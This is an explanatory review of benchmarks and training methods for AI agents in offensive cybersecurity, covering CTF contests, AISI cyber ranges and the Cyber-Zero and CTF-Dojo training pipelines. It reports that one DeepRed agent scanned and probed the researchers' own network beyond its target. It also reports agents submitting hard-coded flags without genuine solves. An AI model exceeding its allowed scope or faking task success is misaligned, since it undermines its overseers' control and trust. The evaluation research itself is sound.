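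The CTF-ABACUS paper shares all eleven of its authors with the D-CIPHER and CTFTiny papers. Of the four benchmarks, CTFTiny had the highest share of genuine solves and the lowest share of unsupported flags, at 8.6%. The way the team chose CTFTiny's challenges could explain this without bias. It selected them partly by how often earlier versions of D-CIPHER and a related agent solved them, so a challenge that didn't run properly in that scaffold was unlikely to be chosen. Outsiders should still rerun the audit on logs from other scaffolds, with other judges, before anyone treats 73% as a general property of CTF scores.

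### Invalid submissions in a student competition

Contest organisers meet the same problem when they read logs by hand. Xi and colleagues run a yearly contest for teams using language models, and most entrants are students. The judges ruled two submissions invalid in 2024 and six in 2025.

In one recurring pattern, the work was plausible until the last line. In a transcript for one cryptography challenge, a script found a weakness shared by two keys and verified the mathematics, but then printed a hard-coded flag instead of computing it. The judges couldn't tell whether the flag came from the documented work or from elsewhere. Copying was easy in the 2025 standard track because the organisers had distributed the challenges with the correct flags included so that teams could check their answers.

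Other submissions were invalid because people had supplied solution steps to an agent that was supposed to work alone. In one web challenge, a prompt named the vulnerabilities and explained how to exploit them. The contest allows such help if a team declares it, and has separate classes for human-guided and hybrid work. In the autonomous class, people may design the agent and its prompts beforehand but can't add hints based on the solution.

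In the 2025 class for newcomers, 14 of 18 teams anticipated these problems and built safety guardrails into their agents, such as blocking direct reads of the flag or requiring evidence from the run before the agent could declare success. Benchmark scaffolds could include similar checks, which would prevent some shortcuts instead of finding them afterwards.

CTF-ABACUS would probably classify the web submission as a genuine solve, even though a person had worked out the attack. Its classification depends on the agent's actions and the flag's first appearance, so the submission would pass if the flag appeared after the agent attacked the target. An auditor also needs the prompts to detect this kind of help. The same problem arises when developers choose trajectories for training only because they contain a correct flag, since neither a correct flag nor a visible attack shows who found the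 solution.

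## DeepRed and the UK AISI network ranges: partial progress and long attacks

Even when an agent gets its flag through a genuine attack, the test is artificial. The agent knows which machine to attack and knows that somebody put a weakness there. Nobody is defending the machine, and the solution usually takes only a few steps. An intruder in a company's network has to find the vulnerable computers among many secure ones, move from one to the next and avoid detection. A paper by He and colleagues identifies this mismatch and contamination as two fundamental problems with current benchmarks.

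PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, included tasks with web application firewalls, which filter out suspicious requests to a website, and every agent scored zero on them. PentestEval, also from 2025, divided a penetration test into six stages. Agents averaged 0.41 on the individual stages, but fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of whole tests. These agents used models that are now old, but long attacks are harder for a reason that doesn't depend on the model. If each step succeeds with probability p and any failure ends the attack, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, an agent would finish a 3-step puzzle 73% of the time and a 32-step attack 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish the long attack about half the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the formula underestimates their chances, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can greatly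 increase the number of completed attacks.

CTF challenges still have practical advantages. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) call them controlled, reproducible and safe in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, but accept that they leave out stealth and interaction with defenders. They are also cheap and quick to run. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the institute chose automated tests partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release. An agent that can't find a flaw in a single website or program probably won't get far in a network full of them. It is less clear whether an agent with the individual skills can combine them in a long attack.

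### DeepRed's checkpoints

DeepRed, a benchmark by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, has ten challenges, each a complete virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The agent works from a second virtual machine on the same private network. It typically has to get into the target as an ordinary user and then gain administrator access. The researchers chose fairly easy machines from the practice site HackMyVM, but no agent captured the final flag on any of them in preliminary tests.

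The team therefore turned the public write-up of each challenge into a list of checkpoints, yes-or-no milestones such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining first access. The agent gets credit for reaching a milestone with any tool. On a machine with eight checkpoints, an agent that completes three before getting stuck scores 37.5%. Cybench's subtasks also gave partial credit, but their questions could guide the agent. DeepRed's agents never see the checkpoints, because a judge applies them to the log after the run.

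The main test gave each of ten models three attempts per challenge, with at most 60 steps per attempt.

| Model | Checkpoints completed | Average steps | Tokens per challenge (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 35% | 57.0 | 31.9 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 22% | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Devstral 2512 | 21% | 53.2 | 56.0 |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 20% | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| Palmyra X5 | 20% | 42.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 48.9 | 28.7 |
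| Nova-2 Lite v1 | 13% | 55.4 | 46.4 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 12% | 23.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 12% | 31.0 | 16.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 5% | 43.6 | 18.8 |

Agents did best on machines with a familiar route from a website to administrator access, and worst where they had to search widely or make sense of something unusual. Most progress came in the first 20 steps. After that, many agents repeated failing commands, started over or redid work because they hadn't saved the results. Several models ran close to the 60-step limit on average, so a higher limit might have raised some scores, though probably not by much if the agents were already stuck.

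The 35% result is weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do, because the researchers excluded any that cost more than $10 per million output tokens. Every checkpoint counts equally, and agents mostly completed the early ones, which involve looking around, so the result doesn't mean the best agent overcame a third of the difficulty. A checkpoint list can also give too little credit to an agent that finds a route missing from the write-up. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case in the runs they reviewed by hand, but they recommend a separate list for each known route.

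Checking a log against a checklist took an expert several hours at first and later up to an hour, so the team automated the work. One language model summarises the log and another judges the summary. On 60 logs, pairs of human raters agreed with a mean kappa of 0.78, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 against the human labels. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges had negative kappas, which means worse agreement than chance. A judge can't give credit for evidence that the summary left out or distorted. The 0.72 is the best of twelve combinations, so agreement on new logs would probably be slightly lower.

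DeepRed lets agents search the web but filters out known write-ups and direct references to the flag. This is a reasonable compromise between a complete ban and the open search that led to so many lookups in the KAIST experiment. The researchers had more trouble keeping the agent inside the test. In one run, it kept going after the target machine shut down, scanned their local network and began probing other systems before the researchers stopped it.

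### Thirty-two steps through a company network

AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for security exercises. Its first two were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes The Last Ones as a network of about 20 computers in four sections. The steps measure partial progress, as DeepRed's checkpoints do.

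AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average on the corporate range rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full attack. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps.

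Progress also rose with the logarithm of inference compute, the computing effort spent while the model works, which AISI measured in tokens. For a given model, the relationship is roughly

average steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

where a and b are constants fitted to that model's results. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, in a later AISI report, 16 with 100 million, so its b is about 6. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about six steps, and each doubling adds nearly two. AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens and noted that an operator needs no particular skill to spend more. But each extra step costs more than the one before. If the line continued, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times as many tokens to average all 32 steps.

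In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this newer model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, within the same 100-million-token limit. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven unsuccessful ones averaged about 18. AISI now estimated that The Last Ones would take a human 20 hours. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the Cooling Tower network and did not finish that range, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

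In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, although its first test had been reported as 2 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The completions do show that models can carry out an attack of this length without help.

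The early ranges required more steps than a CTF challenge but kept some of its other simplifications. AISI planted the weaknesses, gave the agent access to the network from the start, and included no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

### A network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI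 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

Nobody had planted a weakness in Zero Energy, so the models had no assurance that one existed. The network was only partly defended, however. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that it ran automated protection software but had no security team to respond. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation.

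Tests on this scale cost far more than a CTF attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost a median of $429. A full round of DeepRed, with ten models on ten challenges, costs about $70.

### Do CTF scores predict range results?

AISI gives many models both kinds of test, which allows a rough comparison. The table pairs each model's expert-level CTF score, from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, with its first results on The Last Ones.

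| Model | Expert-level CTF tasks solved | Completed runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |

The two models with the best CTF scores were also the first two to finish the range, so the scores are somewhat informative. But three models are too few to establish a correlation, and newer models tend to do better on almost everything. A better test would check whether, among many models released at about the same time, those with higher CTF scores also got further in the ranges.

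Predicting range results from CTF scores is even harder when the scores are near the maximum. In its May tests, AISI had six self-contained tasks that it expected to take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5. The CTF tasks could hardly have predicted a gap of that size, although the gap may be due to chance. Two equally good models, each with a 45% chance of success per run, would differ by three or more successes over ten runs each about a quarter of the time.

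GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87% of its Cybench attempts in the cost study, once OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, but it never solved Zero Energy. A high CTF score is therefore not enough to predict success against a hardened network. A low score is probably more informative, unless it results from refusals, a small budget or a faulty environment.

*RangeFactory* (2026) offers a way to study the difference in more detail. It describes a system for generating ranges and a benchmark of 1,148 of them, made by placing each of 287 attack chains in four different networks. An agent's score is the share of the chain it completed, up to the deepest verified point. Enlarging the surrounding network lowered success moderately but greatly increased the effort agents spent exploring irrelevant machines. In that comparison, the agents already had information about the target services and the necessary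 credentials, so the result probably understates how much harder an attack becomes when the agent has to find its own target.

### Knowledge and practical ability

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compares models' security knowledge with their practical ability. It combines existing and new tests covering more than 10,000 items, from multiple-choice questions to attack-defence contests. Models scored about 70% on knowledge, 20 to 40% in the attack-defence contests and 22% on challenges involving robots. The researchers conclude that knowledge of security does not imply an ability to attack or defend.

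The conclusion is plausible, but the percentages alone don't prove it, because the tests have no common scale. A model can get some multiple-choice answers right by guessing, which rarely works in a contest, and an easier contest would have produced a smaller gap. Performance in the attack-defence contests also varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how well the model and agent program were matched. The researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops one such program, CAI, so they have an interest in showing that a model's knowledge is not enough.

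Ji and colleagues' CTF study independently supports this. According to He and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly answered 88% of the study's 1,996 multiple-choice questions about CTF techniques but did much worse on open-ended versions. It solved 39 InterCode-CTF tasks, and 73 when an agent program retrieved relevant knowledge and gave it better access to the environment. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in applying knowledge at the right moment. But neither study resolves the question about ranges, because both compare quizzes with practical tasks, many of which are themselves CTF challenges.

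### Testing on real systems

Irregular, the testing company behind the SOLVE difficulty scores, argues for testing models on real systems instead of simulated ones. Its paper *FrontierCyber* presents a benchmark of real phones, databases and other software, with their normal defences in place. Nobody plants a vulnerability or tells the model where to look. Irregular argues that strong models now solve most established benchmarks, and that tests based on published vulnerabilities measure a mix of skill and recall. Searching for new flaws in the wild avoids both problems, but the results are hard to compare because they depend on timing, tools and luck. FrontierCyber therefore fixes the system, the starting position and the goal, and lets the model choose its route.

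The agent still proves success by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Without a known solution, there is no write-up to divide into checkpoints, so partial credit needs new methods. Irregular places markers in the system. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the output of a model that should have only browser access, the model has probably got past a protection.

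FrontierCyber is Irregular's product, and the company benefits if AI developers decide that public benchmarks are no longer enough. Irregular reports in its announcement that models solved some challenges and found previously unknown vulnerabilities, but it is saving the detailed results for a later report, so outsiders can't yet check how well the benchmark distinguishes between models. Still, the argument against relying only on public benchmarks is sound, and AISI reached a similar view when it moved to defended networks. Irregular also acknowledges that controlled benchmarks remain essential because they are repeatable and have objective scores.

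Failure is harder to interpret on real systems. A working CTF challenge has a known solution, so an agent that fails it has failed at something solvable. A fully updated phone may have no attack route that anyone could find within the budget. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty in advance and adjusts the estimate after seeing what models achieve, so it can judge a model only across many challenges. The systems also change as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish new ones, so Irregular compares models only when they face the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Anyone can rerun a fixed set of CTF challenges years later, but contamination then becomes a problem.

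## Cyber-Zero: training on simulated sessions

Training a model on successful trajectories normally requires challenges that still run. Contest organisers usually shut down their servers after the event, and the files needed to rebuild them often disappear too. Write-ups last longer because they are only text. Zhuo and colleagues, from Monash University in Australia and Amazon's AWS AI Labs, therefore tried to do without working challenges. In their Cyber-Zero project, first published in August 2025, language models simulated CTF sessions based on old write-ups, without running any commands, and the researchers trained smaller models on the transcripts.

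### Two models act out a session

Two copies of the same model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, produce each session. One plays a contestant. It receives what a human contestant would, such as the description and file names, and each of its replies contains its reasoning and one command. The other has the write-up and the flag. It plays the terminal, the text window where a computer prints its responses, and makes up a plausible response to each command.

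For the shift-cipher puzzle, the transcript would look much like a real one, but the terminal model would supply the file listing and the scrambled line. If the player wrote a script to try the shifts, a real computer would run it and print the result, or an error message if the script had a bug. The terminal model can only predict the output from the script's text. Because it already has the flag, it can print the right answer even if the script would have failed.

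When the player keeps making mistakes, the terminal model may give a short hint, such as a suggestion to look at a certain file again. Zhuo and colleagues call these hints crucial, because without them the player rarely reached the flag and few sessions were usable. They also told the player to make some mistakes deliberately, so that the transcripts would include errors and recoveries. The sessions imitate the commands and layout of EnIGMA, the agent program with interactive tools, so a model trained on them can work in EnIGMA without further adaptation.

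### From write-ups to training data

The researchers collected 6,188 write-ups, which cover 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions. They generated three sessions per write-up, or 18,564 in total, and applied four filters:

1. The player must have submitted exactly the right flag.
2. Each of the player's replies must follow the scaffold's format and contain a single command.
3. The terminal's output must have the right format and resemble that of a real system.
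4. A language model must judge that the session agrees with the write-up.

The team also dropped sessions that were too long for its computing budget. It trained on the remaining 9,464 sessions, about half of those it had generated. The length limit probably removed sessions on hard challenges more often than those on easy ones, since hard challenges tend to take more steps.

### Results in working environments

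The models trained on simulated sessions were tested in real containers, where their commands ran and they had to submit the correct flag. The main experiments used three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model had one attempt at each of 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. The table gives solve rates before and after training.

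| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% → 64.8% | 1.6% → 6.3% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% → 73.6% | 2.6% → 9.9% | 12.5% → 20.0% | 20.1% → 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% → 82.4% | 4.7% → 13.5% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 33.4% |

All three models improved on all three benchmarks, by between 9 and 11.4 points overall. The smallest trained model did slightly better than the largest untrained one. The two smaller trained models also kept their lead over their untrained versions when each had up to five attempts per task. If training had only made the models more consistent at tasks they could already solve occasionally, the untrained versions should have started to catch up.

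The largest gain that Zhuo and colleagues report is 13.1 points in the abstract published with the 2026 conference version, but 11.4 in their November 2026 revision. The 13.1 figure apparently came from mixing denominators. The main table still lists Qwen3-32B's untrained score on InterCode-CTF as 60.0%, which fits 60 solved tasks out of the original 100, while the trained score of 82.4% is out of the 91 tasks that worked. Out of 91, the untrained score is 65.9%, and the overall rate is 22.0%, as the paper reports elsewhere.

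The trained Qwen3-32B, named Cyber-Zero-32B, also solved more than its teacher, DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has about 20 times as many parameters and solved 30.3%. The difference is small enough to be luck, but a student can outperform its teacher here because it learns only from successful sessions. The write-ups and hints also added knowledge from human players that DeepSeek didn't have during its own test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.3%, so the abstract's claim that Cyber-Zero-32B matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a little generous.

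By the paper's totals, Cyber-Zero-32B cost about half a cent per solved task, compared with 18 cents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures leave out the cost of failed attempts. Training raised Qwen3-32B's cost per solved task by about 70%, perhaps because the additional tasks it solved took more steps.

In 2025, Zhuo and colleagues described Cyber-Zero-32B as the best open-weight model for this kind of work. Newer open-weight models have since overtaken it, doing far better in the Cybench cost study, though with a different scaffold and budget. The training method is likely to stay relevant longer than the model, and it is also more concerning, because people can use it without rebuilding any servers. The researchers acknowledge that this lowers the barrier for attackers as well as defenders.

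### Agents trained to fix software

The group also tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of open models that other researchers had trained to fix bugs in software projects. Fixing bugs resembles solving CTF challenges, since the agent reads unfamiliar code, runs commands and reacts to errors. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, solved no tasks on any benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 12.7% of the tasks, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, solved 23.2%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skill does not transfer to security, which requires more exploration and different tools.

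The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software training. The paper calls Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the base model, but SWE-agent-LM started from a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, so some of the gap may have existed before the bug-fixing training. The smaller model's zero is also weak evidence about its knowledge of security, because the researchers found that it failed to follow basic instructions.

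Another result suggests that the problem was mostly one of habits. After training on Cyber-Zero sessions, the smaller SWE-agent-LM solved 16.7% of the tasks, and the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 16.8% after identical training. The larger SWE-agent-LM solved about 26%, compared with 27.9% for the larger Qwen2.5 model. The earlier software training evidently did no lasting damage, but it gave no clear advantage.

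### More challenges or more sessions

Two further experiments varied the amount of training data. In the first, the researchers trained Qwen3 models on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the challenges, always with three sessions per write-up. Scores rose with the number of challenges. On InterCode-CTF, the 14B model solved 58.2% after training on 10% of the challenges and 73.6% after training on all of them.

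The untrained 14B model had solved 60.4%, so the model trained on a tenth of the challenges did slightly worse. The drop is only two tasks and could be chance, or a little imitation may disrupt a model's existing behavior before it has seen enough examples to learn something better. The drop is easy to miss because the paper's main table gives the untrained score as 55.0%, again apparently out of 100 tasks.

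The second experiment kept the challenges the same and varied the number of sessions per write-up from one to three. The 14B model's score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 5.7% to 9.9%. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the gain to variety, because several sessions on the same challenge give the model different lines of reasoning and ways to recover from an error.

In both experiments, the better-performing models were also trained on more sessions. A tenth of the challenges provides roughly a tenth of the sessions, and three sessions per write-up provide three times as many as one. The results support collecting more sessions, but they don't show whether new challenges help more than repeated sessions on old ones. Comparing 3,000 challenges with one session each to 1,000 challenges with three would answer that, and would help the next team decide whether to look for more write-ups or generate more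 sessions from existing ones.

### What an invented terminal can teach

In a working environment, a correct flag proves that the string was available somewhere, even if the agent found it by a shortcut. It proves less in a Cyber-Zero session because the terminal model has the flag from the start and can print it at any point. The fourth filter partly compensates, since a session in which the flag appears without the agent doing anything to reveal it would not agree with the write-up. But a write-up describes a solution and rarely records everything the computer printed, so a language model comparing the two can easily miss a false output.

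One of the published sample sessions, on a cryptography challenge from DownUnderCTF 2021, passed the filters despite such errors. The player wrote a script to check whether the puzzle's unusual arithmetic was a well-known kind in disguise. The two formulas in the script differed by one term, so a real computer would have printed different numbers. The terminal model printed identical ones, and the player treated the match as confirmation. Later, the terminal model printed six numbers that supposedly encoded the flag. The first converts to text that begins with "Y", but the next output was the correct flag, which begins with "D".

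The player in this session also apologises and says "You're right", although nobody has spoken to it. It was probably responding to a hint that is missing from the published transcript. Without the hint, the player changes course for no visible reason and turns out to be correct. A model trained on such passages may imitate that confidence during a real test, when it has no hints to rely on.

Other inventions are harmless. In a forensics session, the terminal model outputs a notice that 150 more lines of a file follow, but the file ends after 21. This hardly affects the lesson, because the player would have scrolled down anyway. Many of a CTF player's decisions, such as which files to open first, which tool to use on each file, and when to give up on an idea, depend only loosely on the exact output. A simulation can teach these habits even if it gets the numbers wrong. It is much less suited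 to teaching a model to check its own work, because in the cryptography session a faulty check came back positive.

The tests in working containers are good evidence that the useful lessons outweighed the harmful ones. The trained models also got stuck less often. Zhuo and colleagues measured the share of runs in which an agent repeated the same action three times in a row, excluding runs that hit the turn or length limit. It fell from 46.4% to 19.2% for the 8B model and from 17.4% to 7.4% for the 32B model. An agent that repeats itself less has more turns left for the puzzle, so part of the gain may come from less repetition rather than new security knowledge.

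Familiarity with the scaffold could be another part, since the models trained on imitations of EnIGMA's interface and took their tests in an updated version of it. It can't be the whole explanation, however. In a further experiment, a model wrote each training session in a single pass instead of acting it out turn by turn. These sessions imitated the same interface, but they were shorter and contained few errors. Training on them made the models much worse:

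| Model and training | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | Cybench runs stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 41.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, single-pass sessions | 25.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, two-model sessions | 64.8% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 60.4% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, single-pass sessions | 34.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 63.6% |
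| Qwen3-14B, two-model sessions | 73.6% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 10.9% |

A model trained only on error-free solutions has no example to follow when a real command fails, and it apparently tries the same thing again. The staged mistakes and the exchange between the two models therefore seem very important, even though every error message in them is made up.

In the experiment with different shares of the challenges, additional training helped less on Cybench than on InterCode-CTF. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that unverified sessions may not capture the sophisticated reasoning that harder challenges require. This is plausible, particularly for cryptography, which accounts for much of Cybench. A language model can imitate a list of files fairly well, but it can't do the arithmetic of a serious attack on a cipher without running code.

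Other explanations also fit the results, though. Small models may gain less on hard tasks whatever they train on, and the length limit probably removed many of the sessions that would have helped most. In the main results, every Qwen3 model also gained slightly more points on Cybench than on NYU CTF Bench, which is the easier set, judging by where its challenges come from. Some of the gain on Cybench may come from familiarity with its contests. Another of the sample sessions uses a challenge from HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse 2025, and Cybench draws on the 2024 edition. Anyone who repeats the training should check the write-ups for overlap with the benchmarks and report results with and without contests from the same series.

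A repeat could also test more directly whether simulated sessions encourage a model to soliloquize, or invent a tool's output itself, by counting how often it does so before and after training. To isolate the effect of simulation, researchers would have to train one copy of the model on simulated sessions and another on real ones, using the same challenges for both. The real sessions require challenges that still run, and *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* describes a collection of 658.

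## CTF-Dojo: training on sessions recorded in working environments

The five researchers behind Cyber-Zero also trained models on sessions whose output came from a real computer instead of a language model. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, they rebuilt 658 old challenges as working containers, let two models attack them, and kept only the sessions in which a model captured the real flag. They trained Qwen3 models on 486 of these sessions, about 5% of the number used in Cyber-Zero (9,464), and the largest model improved almost as much.

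### Packaging the challenges automatically

The challenges come from an archive kept by pwn.college, a security-teaching platform that Arizona State University developed. The team chose it from five public archives because its maintainers keep it up to date, it covers every category, and it includes brief notes on how to run each challenge. The 658 challenges come from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025.

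One of the researchers found that setting up a single old challenge can take an experienced person an hour. The team therefore wrote CTF-Forge, a program that uses the language model DeepSeek-V3-0324 to do the setup. The model first determines from the files and description whether the challenge needs a server. It then writes the instructions for building the container, following guidelines for each category, and finally the files that connect the container to a network and describe the challenge to an agent. This took an average of half a second per container, or less than six minutes for the whole collection.

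The researchers ran CTF-Forge three times on all 658 challenges. After each run, a script checked that each container built and started without errors, and that any service inside it answered on the expected port. In all three runs, 650 challenges passed, which the paper reports as 98%. The researchers also tested the programs in 10% of the containers by hand. The 98% came from the automated script, although the paper's introduction attributes it to "manual validation".

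Neither check shows that every challenge can be solved as its author intended. A server may respond on the right port even though the wrong library version has removed the vulnerability, or a setup mistake may let players read the flag without solving the challenge. Shao and colleagues checked by hand that all 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench were still solvable, and Cybench has a solution script for every task, but CTF-Dojo has no equivalent for its full set of challenges.

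Four challenges in the archive rejected the correct flag, a fault that a container can have even if it passes every automated check. The team noticed because the models kept submitting the same answer. In one case, from ångstromCTF 2019, a model repaired a damaged PDF and found the flag in the text, and a public write-up confirmed the answer.

### From 1,006 successes to 486 training sessions

The two teacher models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, each had six attempts per challenge, with up to 40 turns per attempt. They worked in the updated version of EnIGMA that the team had used for Cyber-Zero. They captured a flag in 1,006 attempts, about 13% of the 7,896 they would have made if both used all six attempts on every challenge.

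These successes covered 274 challenges, some of them many times. To stop easy puzzles from dominating the training data, the team kept at most two sessions per challenge. It also removed duplicates and sessions longer than 32,768 tokens. This left 486 sessions, with two from each of 212 challenges and one from each of the other 62.

| Category | Challenges packaged | Solved by at least one teacher |
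|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 228 | 141 (62%) |
| Binary exploitation | 163 | 20 (12%) |
| Reverse engineering | 123 | 52 (42%) |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 36 (42%) |
| Forensics | 38 | 17 (45%) |
| Web | 21 | 8 (38%) |
| Total | 658 | 274 (42%) |

About half of the solved challenges are cryptography. Binary exploitation makes up a quarter of the collection but only 7% of the solved challenges, so the training data contained few examples of it. These challenges are often very hard, but the automatic packaging may also have reduced the number solved, because an attack on a program's memory can depend on the exact version of a library.

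### Hints from write-ups

The researchers gave the teachers hints to get more successes. They collected 8,361 write-ups from CTFtime and matched 252 of them to 150 challenges (23% of the set). They deleted any flags from these write-ups and added the remaining text to the teacher's prompt, with an instruction to use the ideas without referring to the write-up. They later removed all write-up text from the recorded sessions.

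The team measured the effect of hints on six models, which solved an average of 168 challenges without hints and 217 with them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most, from 36.2% to 46.4% of the collection. Of the two teachers, Qwen3-Coder went from 23.9% to 32.5%, but DeepSeek only from 30.4% to 33.9%. The effect of hints on the training data therefore probably depended heavily on the teacher.

The paper concludes that write-ups are "crucial for training", but the experiment measured only how many challenges the models solved while they had the write-ups as hints. The team did not compare a model trained with the hinted sessions to one trained without them. More sessions probably help, but hinted sessions may be worse examples to learn from. A teacher model that has read the solution can go straight to the right idea, and once the write-up is removed, nothing in the session explains why it chose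 that idea. A student model may learn to commit to a method just as quickly without evidence for it.

Deleting the write-up text doesn't solve this problem. The teacher had instructions to hide its source, so a session can contain no text from the write-up and still depend on it at every step.

### Randomised environments

CTF-Forge can also rebuild a challenge with different settings for each attempt. It changes port numbers, file locations, timestamps and installed packages, and adds code that does nothing. If the challenge generates its flag when it starts, each attempt also gets a new flag, so a teacher can't solve it by remembering a published one. Other challenges in the archive have fixed flags, stored only as hashes that can confirm a submitted flag without revealing it. A teacher could still solve these from memory.

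With four attempts per challenge, the changes raised the number of challenges solved from 169 to 211 for Qwen3-Coder and from 156 to 217 for DeepSeek. This is surprising because extra code should, if anything, make a challenge harder. When Honarvar and colleagues added useless code to challenges, solve rates fell.

The paper's main explanation is that variety prevents "brittle overfitting" to details of the environment. That could apply to a student trained on the sessions, but the teachers weren't learning during this experiment and started each attempt afresh, so they couldn't overfit. The paper also suggests that a rebuild may repair a configuration error that would otherwise ruin every attempt. This seems more likely, and it fits the finding that the advantage grew with the number of attempts. It can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers already did better in the randomised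 environments with a single attempt.

If repairs account for much of the gain, dozens of containers that passed the automated checks were faulty in at least one build. The researchers could test this by replaying a known solution in both versions of each container.

### Results

The team tested the trained models on the same 323 tasks as Cyber-Zero, with the same scaffold, 40 turns and one attempt per task. The table uses the untrained models' scores from the Cyber-Zero section, where the InterCode-CTF scores count only that benchmark's 91 working tasks.

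| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All tasks | Cyber-Zero, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% → 53.8% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% → 71.4% | 2.6% → 5.7% | 12.5% → 17.5% | 20.1% → 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% → 83.5% | 4.7% → 10.4% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 31.9% | 33.4% |

Training raised the number of tasks the 32B model solved from 71 to 103, a gain of 9.9 percentage points. The abstract reports 11.6 points because it uses an older score for the untrained model. The 9.9-point gain is nearly three standard errors by the rough method used in earlier sections, so it is unlikely to be luck. The model improved most on the easiest benchmark, where it solved 16 more tasks, compared with 11 more on NYU CTF Bench and 5 more on Cybench.

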